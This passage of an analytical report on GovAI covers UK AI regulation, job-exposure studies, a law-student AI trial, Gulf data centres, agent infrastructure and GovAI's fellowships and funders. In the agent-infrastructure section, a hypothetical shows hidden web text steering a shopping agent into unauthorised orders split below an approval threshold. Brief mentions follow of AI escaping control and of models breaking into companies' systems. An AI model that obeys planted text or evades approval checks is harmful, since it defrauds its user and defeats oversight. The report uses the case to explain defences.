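"Flexible" means that the regulator could change its requirements as the technology changed. Ritchie and colleagues suggested covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the fixed threshold would not cover them. If the largest run had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the relative threshold would cover every model above 5 × 10²⁵. A flexible regulator could switch from one threshold to the other,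 or add criteria such as the number of users, without a new Act of Parliament.

AISI would stay separate and provide technical advice. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and they might be less open with a body that could punish them.

Ritchie and colleagues also responded to the argument that only the uses of AI should be regulated. They replied that other industries have rules at several stages. For example, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly. They also addressed the worry that regulation would slow growth, arguing that most of the economic gain will come from using AI, so rules for a few developers need not slow growth much.

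They took the third objection more seriously. Britain is a fairly small market, and a company that disliked its rules might leave, so they wanted Britain to stay close to the EU's requirements and to what companies had already promised at the Seoul summit. This makes companies less likely to leave, but it also limits what the regulator would add. A law that turns existing promises into duties matters most when a company wants to drop one, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

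### What happened to the bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the new government repeated the aim in vaguer terms in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, but did not commit to a bill. On 10 October, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, another British think tank, held a workshop on what such a bill might contain.

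In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Ritchie and colleagues thought ministers might fear losing foreign investment, especially from American companies. A March review by the law firm Ashurst, *United Kingdom* (2025), also described a mood in favour of light regulation. By mid-year people expected a "comprehensive" AI bill that would also address a long dispute over copyright, but it has not appeared.

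In autumn 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who copies material without a licence risks being sued by its owners, which is different from being forbidden to train a model.

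A few days later the government began to explore a narrower route. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that ministers might use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and that they would also look at how to report near misses. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government then tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. At the end of November the bill had not become law.

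*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a model's release or duty to report incidents. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety.

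Burnham's answer was mainly international. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's G20 presidency, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). One of its aims would be to let independent experts check how developers manage risk. A week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law for Britain and said that the law should not require independent testing before release. Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also worried that a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American systems.

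Ritchie and colleagues had tried to avoid this danger by copying existing commitments and keeping AISI separate. The fear is reasonable if Britain alone imposes unusual demands, but less convincing for duties the same companies already have in the EU or California. Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the inspection powers the government sought in October, unless ministers mean to keep those for emergencies.

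### GovAI's effect on words and decisions

GovAI's clearest influence on British policy is the term "frontier AI". Ritchie and colleagues trace its spread to the 2023 debate over regulation and cite Anderljung's paper to define it. The government added the term to the Taskforce's name two months after that paper came out. However, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had also used the term that July, when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

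The government also used the term differently. Anderljung and colleagues had defined a frontier model by how dangerous it could be. The Bletchley Declaration defined it mainly as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, which is closer to the definition some of the paper's authors had wanted.

Decisions that GovAI changed are harder to find. The best candidate dates from February 2024, when Sunak's government accepted that all countries would eventually want binding requirements for the most capable models. It had called such action premature less than a year earlier, and in the meantime GovAI had argued for regulation and lent staff to the science department. But several MPs, peers and other think tanks had also pressed for regulation, and the government still proposed no law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, called the government's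 approach "all eyes, no hands", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *UK AI regulation all eyes no hands*.

Since then the government has spent more on testing, and AISI now has over a hundred technical experts. GovAI supported that work, but so did the leading AI companies. Ministers from both main parties have so far declined to pass the law that GovAI's researchers wanted.

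## Research on jobs, data centres and AI agents, and the move to Washington

GovAI's advice to the British government was mainly about the safety of frontier models. Since 2023 its researchers have also studied which jobs AI could affect, whether AI helps law students, what data centres cost in different countries, and how to hold AI agents to account. Much of this work is aimed at Washington, where GovAI began to build a team in 2025.

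### Scoring jobs for exposure

The research on jobs builds on a paper that Sam Manning co-wrote at OpenAI, before he worked at GovAI. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much American work large language models could speed up. The first "GPTs" in the title are the models behind ChatGPT, and the second are general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine.

The team used a database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. There were three possible labels:

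- E0: it could not.
- E1: a chatbot could do so by itself.
- E2: a chatbot could not do so by itself, but software built on one could.

The main exposure score for an occupation is the share of tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. E2 tasks count for half because someone has to pay for the extra software.

For interpreters and translators, the human raters' labels gave 76.5 per cent direct exposure and a main score of 82.4 per cent. These figures fit a list of 17 tasks, with 13 labelled E1, two E2 and two E0:

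13 ÷ 17 = 76.5 per cent

(13 + ½ × 2) ÷ 17 = 82.4 per cent

Translating a short text is an E1 task under the team's rules. Searching a client's archive for earlier translations would be E2, and work that depends on face-to-face contact would be E0.

A high score does not mean that interpreters will lose their jobs. If an agency with ten translators halves the time it spends on each page, it needs only five for the same amount of work, but all ten if lower prices double demand. Eloundou and colleagues therefore defined exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

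"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks.

The labels are rough. The raters knew the models well but not most of the jobs, and their labels matched GPT-4's only about two-thirds of the time. The raters also had to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year. Current models have neither limit, so the scores probably understate exposure in 2026.

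Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, applied the scores to 7,894 publicly traded American companies by counting how many people each employed in every occupation. A company with ten interpreters and 90 dishwashers, for example, would score 8.2 per cent. The average company had 17 per cent of its workers' tasks directly exposed, and a main score of 47 per cent, which assumes partial integration of AI into the software its workers use. The second figure is not a share of tasks. It is the 17 per cent plus half of another 60 per cent that would need extra software:

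17 + ½ × 60 = 47

Technology companies were among the most exposed. The company scores reuse the 2023 labels, so they show where effects might appear but add no new evidence about what AI can do.

### What has happened to employment

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

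The 19 per cent figure measures how far employment in the exposed group has fallen behind that in the less exposed group, not the share of exposed workers who lost their jobs. If each group had started with 100 jobs and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would have 89. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the gap was about 15 per cent in July 2025 and came mainly from less hiring, not from layoffs. The essay also lists the study's caveats: the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of it predates the wide use of generative AI, and it is larger in the payroll data than in some national surveys.

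Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, although an occupation's exposure score is the same for beginners and veterans. Employers may value knowledge that a list of tasks leaves out. Eloundou and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness in their method.

However, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) used a national survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change the result. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take a different one.

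The evidence so far supports the distinction between exposure and job loss, and makes it more useful to know who could cope with losing a job. According to Brookings, Manning and Aguirre have since studied which groups and places are most exposed and which are more likely to adapt.

### A trial with law students

Exposure scores are guesses about how much time AI could save. Manning and Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, led an experiment that measured the time saved on legal work. In autumn 2024, a total of 127 law students at Minnesota and the University of Michigan each completed six assignments, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources. The team randomly assigned students to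 one of three groups, which used the tools on different assignments.

LawSites (2025) reported these results from the first version of the paper.

| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, where it improved significantly | 10–28% higher | 8–15% higher |
| Time, on five of the six assignments | 12–28% less | 14–37% less |
| Productivity gain | 34–140% | 38–115% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts or cases) in all the work | 11 | 3 |

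Quality rose on four of the six assignments, mostly because the writing was clearer, better organised and more professional. The o1-preview model also improved the legal analysis on three. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The work of students using Vincent AI contained about as many fabrications as that of students without AI.

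The productivity figures need care. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), productivity is the quality score, from 1 to 7, divided by the number of minutes the student reported. Even if the largest gain in quality and the largest saving of time with o1-preview had come on the same assignment, they would combine to only about 78 per cent:

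1.28 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1.78

The reported maximum of 140 per cent is probably higher because the team averaged each student's own ratio, so a few very fast students could raise the result considerably. The time savings are a better guide for a law firm planning its work. The journal version, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), gave a narrower range of 50 to 130 per cent.

The team registered the trial in December 2024, about six weeks after the students finished, so registration gave less protection than usual against choosing measures to suit the results. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and the maker of Vincent AI gave free access to their tools but no money.

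Faster work by students doesn't necessarily make legal services cheaper. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that three bottlenecks stand between capable AI and affordable legal help. One is regulation, because rules against practising law without a licence may keep consumers from making full use of AI.

### The cost of building in the Gulf

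American cloud companies have been considering the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for large data centres. Michael (2025), in *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre there and in the United States, and found similar totals. The United States had cheaper energy, a more suitable natural environment and an established data centre industry, but buildings cost more and permits took longer.

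If that is right, low costs do not explain the companies' interest. Michael suggested that they may be attracted by subsidies, expect costs in the UAE to fall, hope an investment will bring in business, or want an alternative if American projects run late.

The estimates are provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the UAE. The model also leaves out differences in how long a very large centre must wait for a grid connection, which could matter more than any of the costs. A centre that opens a year late loses a year of earnings, and by then the chips its owner planned to use may no longer be the best available. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi, were due to start running before the end of 2026, according to Data Center World's *The UAE's $25 Billion AI Gold Rush*, and should provide some real figures.

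The decision also depends on strategy and the risk of theft, as well as cost. Soliman (2025) argued in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* that partnerships with the Gulf states could help the United States outpace China. On theft, CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that researchers who toured a data centre belonging to the Emirati company G42 found no evidence against the company's claim to match normal American commercial security. They doubted whether security at that level, in either country, would be enough as AI becomes more capable.

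### Infrastructure for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions, such as buying goods online. Developers usually try to make agents safe by changing the agents themselves, for instance through training. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues argued that this would not be enough. They proposed "agent infrastructure", technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that identify who is responsible for it, shape its dealings with others, and help detect and repair harm. Road safety similarly relies on traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates as well as driver training.

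Suppose a café owner asks her agent to buy 40 chairs from a supplier that also uses an agent. The purchase would involve most of the parts they describe.

1. Before the sale, a trusted intermediary checks the owner's identity and links it to her agent's ID. The supplier learns that a real business is responsible for the agent, but not her private details.
2. The ID carries a certificate stating that the agent needs her approval for any payment above €500.
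3. The agent enters the supplier's site through a channel reserved for agents, and the two agents agree a price of €2,000.
4. An oversight layer, which watches for actions that need a person's attention, stops the payment until the owner approves it.
5. Hidden text on a web page then tricks her agent into ordering 400 more chairs in instalments of €450, each too small to need approval.
6. The owner reports the incident. The supplier uses the ID to find all the orders and temporarily closes the agent channel, while human customers can still buy.
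7. An auditor examines the agent's records and certifies that someone tampered with its instructions. The supplier cancels the extra orders and returns the money.

The last step is easy if the chairs are still in the warehouse but hard once they have been delivered. The other parts have weaknesses too. IDs could help criminals find valuable targets, and linking agents to people reduces anonymity, which can endanger whistleblowers. A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Chan and colleagues cited TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

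IDs for AI agents are useful only if many websites recognise them, whereas a company can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other company has one. Such infrastructure also works best on agents that access systems through authorised channels. An ID scheme would not have stopped the models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, though better monitoring might have.

Companies have built some of the infrastructure, especially for communication. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) lists Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents from different systems work together. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt these protocols because they make agents more useful. They have less commercial reason to support incident reports and refunds, which mainly protect other people. In 2025 Chan also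 studied whether the EU AI Act may require labels on agents' activity, and began contributing to the EU's code of practice on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

### The Washington office

GovAI opened its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and hired two visiting researchers that year to work on American policy. By mid-2026 it had six US policy researchers and hoped to expand the team, "potentially to dozens of staff", according to GovAI's advertisement for a head of US policy.

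The Washington office was still at an early stage. GovAI says it launched the office in 2025, but its job advertisement *DC Chief of Staff*, which had an August 2026 deadline, listed helping to find and set up the premises among the duties. GovAI had not yet appointed a head of US policy, and the chief of staff would help run the search. GovAI also planned a part-time policy course that autumn for congressional and executive branch staff.

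### Politics or progress in AI

Some of the new subjects follow American politics. In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration told the Department of Labor to improve how it measures AI's effects on work. Manning then wrote about how the department could do so. GovAI's aims for 2026 include helping to carry out the plan and studying American competitiveness. It also worked on promoting American exports, a different emphasis from its earlier work on controlling who gets advanced chips.

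The research on jobs and agents is harder to attribute to the change of president. Eloundou and colleagues finished their paper in 2023, the law students did their assignments before or around the November 2024 election, and the paper on agent infrastructure came out three days before Donald Trump took office. Dafoe's 2018 agenda already covered job losses. By 2025 there was also much more to study, because AI could do enough office work for researchers to measure its effects, and agents could act on the web.

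GovAI mostly gives AI's progress as its reason. Garfinkel wrote that the transformation the founders had expected was under way, and that officials lacked basic information about AI's effect on productivity. People outside GovAI were asking similar questions. Fairlie and Wu quote Bill Gates and Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, on their worries about jobs for young people.

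GovAI's reason for being in Washington is more practical. The chief of staff would "operate where AI policy is being decided". GovAI says it wants to be an honest broker that responds to policymakers' needs and produces unbiased analysis. These aims can conflict, because officials who choose the questions may leave out embarrassing ones. The data centre study is some evidence of independence, since it undercut a simple commercial argument for building in the Gulf. GovAI also still works on extreme risks. In November 2026 its front page featured research on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would compress years of progress into months, alongside a study of autonomous drones.

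## The fellowship and where its alumni go

GovAI's work in Washington started largely with a fellowship. Training people is half of its stated mission, and it runs three main programmes: a three-month fellowship, a one-year post for researchers and a part-time course on AI policy.

### How the programmes work

The Seasonal Fellowship is a full-time job in GovAI's London or Washington office. Fellows choose a project in the first two weeks, with advice from a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network, and spend the other ten weeks carrying it out. They also attend weekly seminars, question experts and comment on one another's drafts. GovAI encourages them to discuss their next job with its staff and contacts.

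London fellows in winter 2027 will earn £12,000, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. They had to pass three selection rounds. The first was a written application, followed for some by a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. The second was a paid work test, and the third was an interview with reference checks. GovAI looks for clear and even-handed writing, useful expertise, good judgement about which questions to pursue, and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. It does not require a degree.

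In summer 2026 GovAI added an Applied Track in London for people who want to work in the field without doing research. It wanted applicants with experience in areas such as communications, fundraising, events and operations, because organisations in the field were short of such staff. Earlier projects of this kind included organising an event and planning communications for a new AI safety group, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*. The first Applied fellows chose their own projects, but GovAI and partner organisations will propose the projects for 2027.

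Research Scholars stay for a year and have more freedom. They can write papers, advise officials or start an organisation, and some go on secondment to a government department. In 2025 GovAI offered scholars in London between £75,000 and £95,000, according to GovAI's *Research Scholar*. GovAI had 15 scholars that year and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. The contract is not renewable, but scholars can apply for longer posts. Sophie Williams, who co-wrote GovAI's papers on downstream developers and embedded evaluators, was a scholar before she became a research fellow.

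The Policy Program is for people who are working or studying. Sixteen people completed the remote version in 2025. In autumn 2026 GovAI ran a free 12-week version for think-tank researchers and staff of Congress and the executive branch. It took five hours a week, with evening classes, and covered subjects from chips and energy to state and federal bills. Participants could list the course on their CVs only if they attended at least nine sessions, wrote a policy memo or opinion article, and passed an interview-based exam.

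GovAI has also begun to recruit "entrepreneurs-in-residence", who get a year's salary and $150,000 from partner funders to start something new. Former participants in its programmes had already founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for frontier developers, and the Safe AI Forum, which organises international talks on AI safety.

### The odds of getting in

Applications for the Seasonal Fellowship rose more than 14-fold in one year.

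| Year | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |
| 2026 | nearly 20,000 | around 100 | 0.5% |

The number of fellows for 2023 follows from GovAI's statement that 36 was a 50 per cent increase. The rates are approximate because some people apply in one year for a place in the next.

GovAI's 2025 report gives two totals for that year's fellows. Garfinkel's introduction gives 74, while the training section gives 81 and reports a 125 per cent increase on 2024, which fits 81 exactly. Using 74 would make the acceptance rate 0.41 per cent, so the choice of total makes little difference to the rate.

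The 2026 figures come from GovAI's job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. Washington is even more selective than London, with cohorts of about 20 and an acceptance rate of 0.2 per cent, according to GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. That implies about 10,000 applications for each Washington cohort. The programme is still growing. In September 2026, GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* described cohorts of 60 to 70 across the two offices, twice a year, which would mean 120 to 140 fellows a year.

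A low acceptance rate doesn't show how good the fellows are. If 9,000 of 10,000 applicants have no realistic chance, only the other 1,000 are competing, and GovAI doesn't publish how many people reach each round. But it clearly has far more applicants than it can assess closely. *Hiring Associate*, another GovAI advertisement, describes the task as finding the best 30 candidates among 15,000 without missing anyone suitable.

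### Jobs after the fellowship

About 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship, according to GovAI. Most of the others are studying for a further degree, doing temporary work or working in another field, such as technical AI safety. GovAI published the 60 per cent figure in early 2026, when few if any of the 2025 fellows had been out of the programme for a year, so it describes the smaller, earlier cohorts. The rate could change as the programme grows.

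GovAI's annual reports name the places where recent fellows have gone:

| | Fellows of 2024 | Fellows of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | British science department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | AISI |
| Industry | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |
| Think tanks and non-profits | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, Safe AI Forum |

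The reports name the places fellows went, including Anthropic, but do not give the number of fellows at each. Research Scholars have gone to similar employers, including AISI, the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay, an outsider to GovAI, looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including 118 from GovAI. He estimated that around 80 per cent of alumni across the nine programmes still worked in AI safety. About 4.5 per cent worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams.

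Clay's 80 per cent is compatible with GovAI's 60 because he counted people working anywhere in AI safety, which GovAI treats as a different field. His figure is also rougher, because he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and relied partly on his own judgement. He also found people through their LinkedIn profiles, where those who have left the field may be less likely to list an old fellowship.

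### Three careers

Claire Dennis was a fellow at ERA, another programme for AI researchers, before she joined GovAI as a Research Scholar. She was the lead author of the 2024 paper about which parts of AI policy need international rules. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft and calls the ERA fellowship a turning point in her career. Both programmes can therefore claim some credit for her current job.

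Calvin Duff came to GovAI after ten years in the British Foreign Office, where he served as vice consul in Hong Kong and led its reporting on national security trials. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists him as one of 36 fellows. He studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. He then became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

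Jamie Bernardi had already co-founded BlueDot Impact, a charity that runs introductory courses on AI safety and governance, when he became a GovAI fellow in winter 2024. During the fellowship he co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, on how societies can defend themselves once dangerous AI is widely available. He continued this work in a fellowship at IAPS, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*, and afterwards planned to look for a job in British AI policy.

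These three are too few to represent several hundred alumni, and they are people whose biographies other fellowship programmes chose to publish. But all three had relevant experience before GovAI selected them, which seems to be common. GovAI's fellows have included senior officials, Senate staff, lawyers, a bestselling author and a nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize. Many such people could probably have found work in AI governance without a fellowship.

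### Whether the fellowship made the difference

In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact in the field by 50 per cent. Respondents gave much of the credit to the people they had met. In the most recent survey, respondents put the gain in impact at about 40 per cent. Around 90 per cent of fellows say the programme did much more for their long-term career than whatever they would otherwise have done.

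The two estimates from 2024 measure different things. Suppose the fellowship only lets someone start work in AI governance a year earlier. Over a 30-year career, that adds one year to 29, or about 3 per cent. If the important decisions about AI will come soon, so that only the next five years matter, it adds one year to four, or 25 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, most respondents must also have believed that the fellowship got them a better job or made them better at their work.

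These estimates could easily be wrong, because nobody can observe the career they would have had otherwise. People who enjoyed three paid months among interesting colleagues may overestimate the benefit, and those who got nothing from the programme have less reason to fill in a survey. "Impact" also has no unit, so two people who benefited equally may give figures as different as 10 and 50 per cent.

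The 60 per cent employment figure is more objective, but it lacks a comparison group. GovAI chooses the most promising of thousands of applicants, nearly all of whom want to work in the field. If half of the fellows would have found such jobs anyway, the programme made the difference for only one in ten, or about eight people in a cohort of 81 rather than 49.

The best comparison for fellows is people GovAI almost accepted. Suppose it scores its finalists out of 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more. A finalist with 81 is probably no more able or motivated than one with 79, but only the first gets a fellowship. If 60 per cent of those just above the cutoff have a job in AI governance a year later, compared with 40 per cent of those just below it, the fellowship probably caused most of the difference. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

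Such a study is within GovAI's means. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 40 per cent, it would need about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94 people

in each group. If a third of the roughly 100 fellows a year are close to the line, three years of records would be enough. Detecting a difference of ten points would take about 384 people in each group, or more than a decade at that rate. Severe selection helps here, because it leaves many strong candidates just below the line.

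GovAI has already built a database of its alumni's careers. It would have to track the rejected finalists in the same way, ideally through someone who did not know who had been accepted. If its final choices depend too much on discussion to produce a clear cut-off, it could fill the last ten places in each cohort by drawing lots among 20 equally good finalists. With four cohorts a year, that would give 40 accepted and 40 rejected finalists to compare annually.

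Neither study would answer every question. Some rejected finalists would go to ERA or IAPS instead, so the results would partly compare GovAI with its rivals. They would also apply only to borderline candidates, who may gain more from the fellowship than someone with ten years in the Foreign Office. If a fellow gets a job at AISI that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, the fellow benefits much more than AISI does.

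Clay wrote that several heads of fellowships wanted to know what share of people would have entered the field anyway, and listed this among the open questions. A grantmaker replied that they found such programmes puzzling to evaluate. GovAI has shown interest too, since its new programme manager is to test whether each new route into the field works better than the alternatives.

### A remedy for scarce expertise or a narrow channel

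Garfinkel's case for the programmes is that governments must make decisions about AI but have too few people who understand it. Governments seem to agree, as the British science department, DSIT, has its own scheme for borrowing outside experts part-time for a year and began recruiting a fourth group for autumn 2026. If posts would otherwise stay empty or go to people who know little about AI, even a modest number of trained candidates is valuable.

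The opposing view is that a few programmes with similar ideas and funders may decide who advises the state. This worry has become prominent in American politics. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, the movement from which GovAI partly grew, for promoting AI "doom", although critics call the attacks a distraction from public concern about AI's risks (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) objected that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser to President Biden, had hired people with ties to CSET, the research centre he had founded. A major investor in Anthropic had funded CSET, and the new staff went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. The same complaint could apply to any organisation that trains future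 officials, and some GovAI fellows hope to work for AI developers.

Clay's data give some support to both sides. Among people who had done GovAI's fellowship, he counted 13 who had also done ERA's, nine who had done IAPS's and seven who had done one with Talos, a European programme. That suggests a fairly close circle. But only 15 of the 118 people from GovAI had done another fellowship first, so most came from outside the circle. The true number may be somewhat higher than 15, because people often leave junior programmes off their profiles.

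GovAI's selection could narrow the range of views even among newcomers. GovAI asks for people who want to devote their careers to AI governance, and someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated is less likely to want such a career. Several of the organisations that have proposed Applied projects, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, also fund GovAI. But GovAI says its Washington programme is committed to "intellectual diversity and bipartisanship", and its alumni have gone to the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as to the Department of War. GovAI has not published figures on fellows' political views.

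American officials can also learn about AI from groups with different opinions. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers congressional staff a six-week course with a "market-oriented lens". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* is a course for conservatives, including officials, and lists Palantir's chief technology officer among the people involved. With several such courses available, no single group is likely to shape all of American AI policy, though each may mainly reach people who already agree with it.

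The danger of uniformity is greater in small specialist bodies. If 60 per cent of 81 fellows find jobs in the field, that is about 49 people a year, spread over several countries and many employers. They would have little effect on a large department. But AISI has just over a hundred technical experts, so ten hires from one programme could noticeably change the mix of opinions there. Publishing the number of alumni at each employer would show whether this has happened.

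## Ties to AI developers and funders

Some of GovAI's fellows go on to work for the companies it studies. GovAI is also linked to those companies through its affiliates, its co-authors, several current or former board members, and its funders' investments. Because GovAI describes its analysis as independent, these ties matter even if no company has ever asked it to change its work.

### Grants to GovAI

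GovAI's annual reports name its largest donors but not how much each gave, though some donors publish the amounts. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totaling $12,994,152. It recommended another $2.8 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), which also mentions a May grant without giving the amount. The total is about $15.8 million, excluding the May grant and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants for Dafoe's research at Yale and Oxford.

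| Year | Known grants from Open Philanthropy | GovAI's spending | Grants as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 million | $3.9 million | 77% |
| 2024 | $3.5 million | $6.07 million | 58% |
| 2025 | at least $6.2 million | $11.9 million | at least 52% |

Over the three years, the known grants equal 58 per cent of what GovAI spent. The yearly shares are rough because a grant can cover more than one year. For example, a $400,000 award in November 2024 was for two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The apparent fall since 2023 is weak evidence that GovAI has become less dependent, because the last row leaves out the May grant and any made after June.

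If Coefficient's true share of GovAI's 2025 funding was 58 per cent, GovAI would have survived without that money, but at well under half its size. It would have had about $5 million to spend, less than in 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to fund. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $756,000 for GovAI. Of this, $696,000 was a pledge to match gifts from other donors, so GovAI had to raise outside money to receive it.

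Two of the fund's evaluators had ties to GovAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was on its board, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is now one of its affiliates. The evaluators worked in three groups, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's recommended nothing for GovAI while Kasirzadeh's recommended $318,000. Most of the rest of GovAI's recommended funding came from an average of all the evaluators' judgements. These are group totals, so they don't show whether Ó hÉigeartaigh or Kasirzadeh had input on GovAI.

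In its report for 2024, GovAI said it wanted to rely less on a "relatively small number of donors" and planned to hire a professional fundraiser. Its large donors that year also included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous individuals. Outsiders can't check whether these individuals work for an AI developer or own shares in one. For 2025, GovAI named Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with many donors on two giving websites.

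### Funders with stakes in AI companies

Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part. The Center, the Swiss non-profit behind the Cooperative AI Foundation, was one of the first three funders of GovAI after it left Oxford.

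The Citizens, a British campaign group, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit.

An investor in Anthropic gains when the company's value rises. Strict regulation could lower that value, but rules that Anthropic already meets might hurt its competitors more. A funder with such an investment therefore has a financial interest in how AI is regulated, though it isn't obvious which policy would serve that interest.

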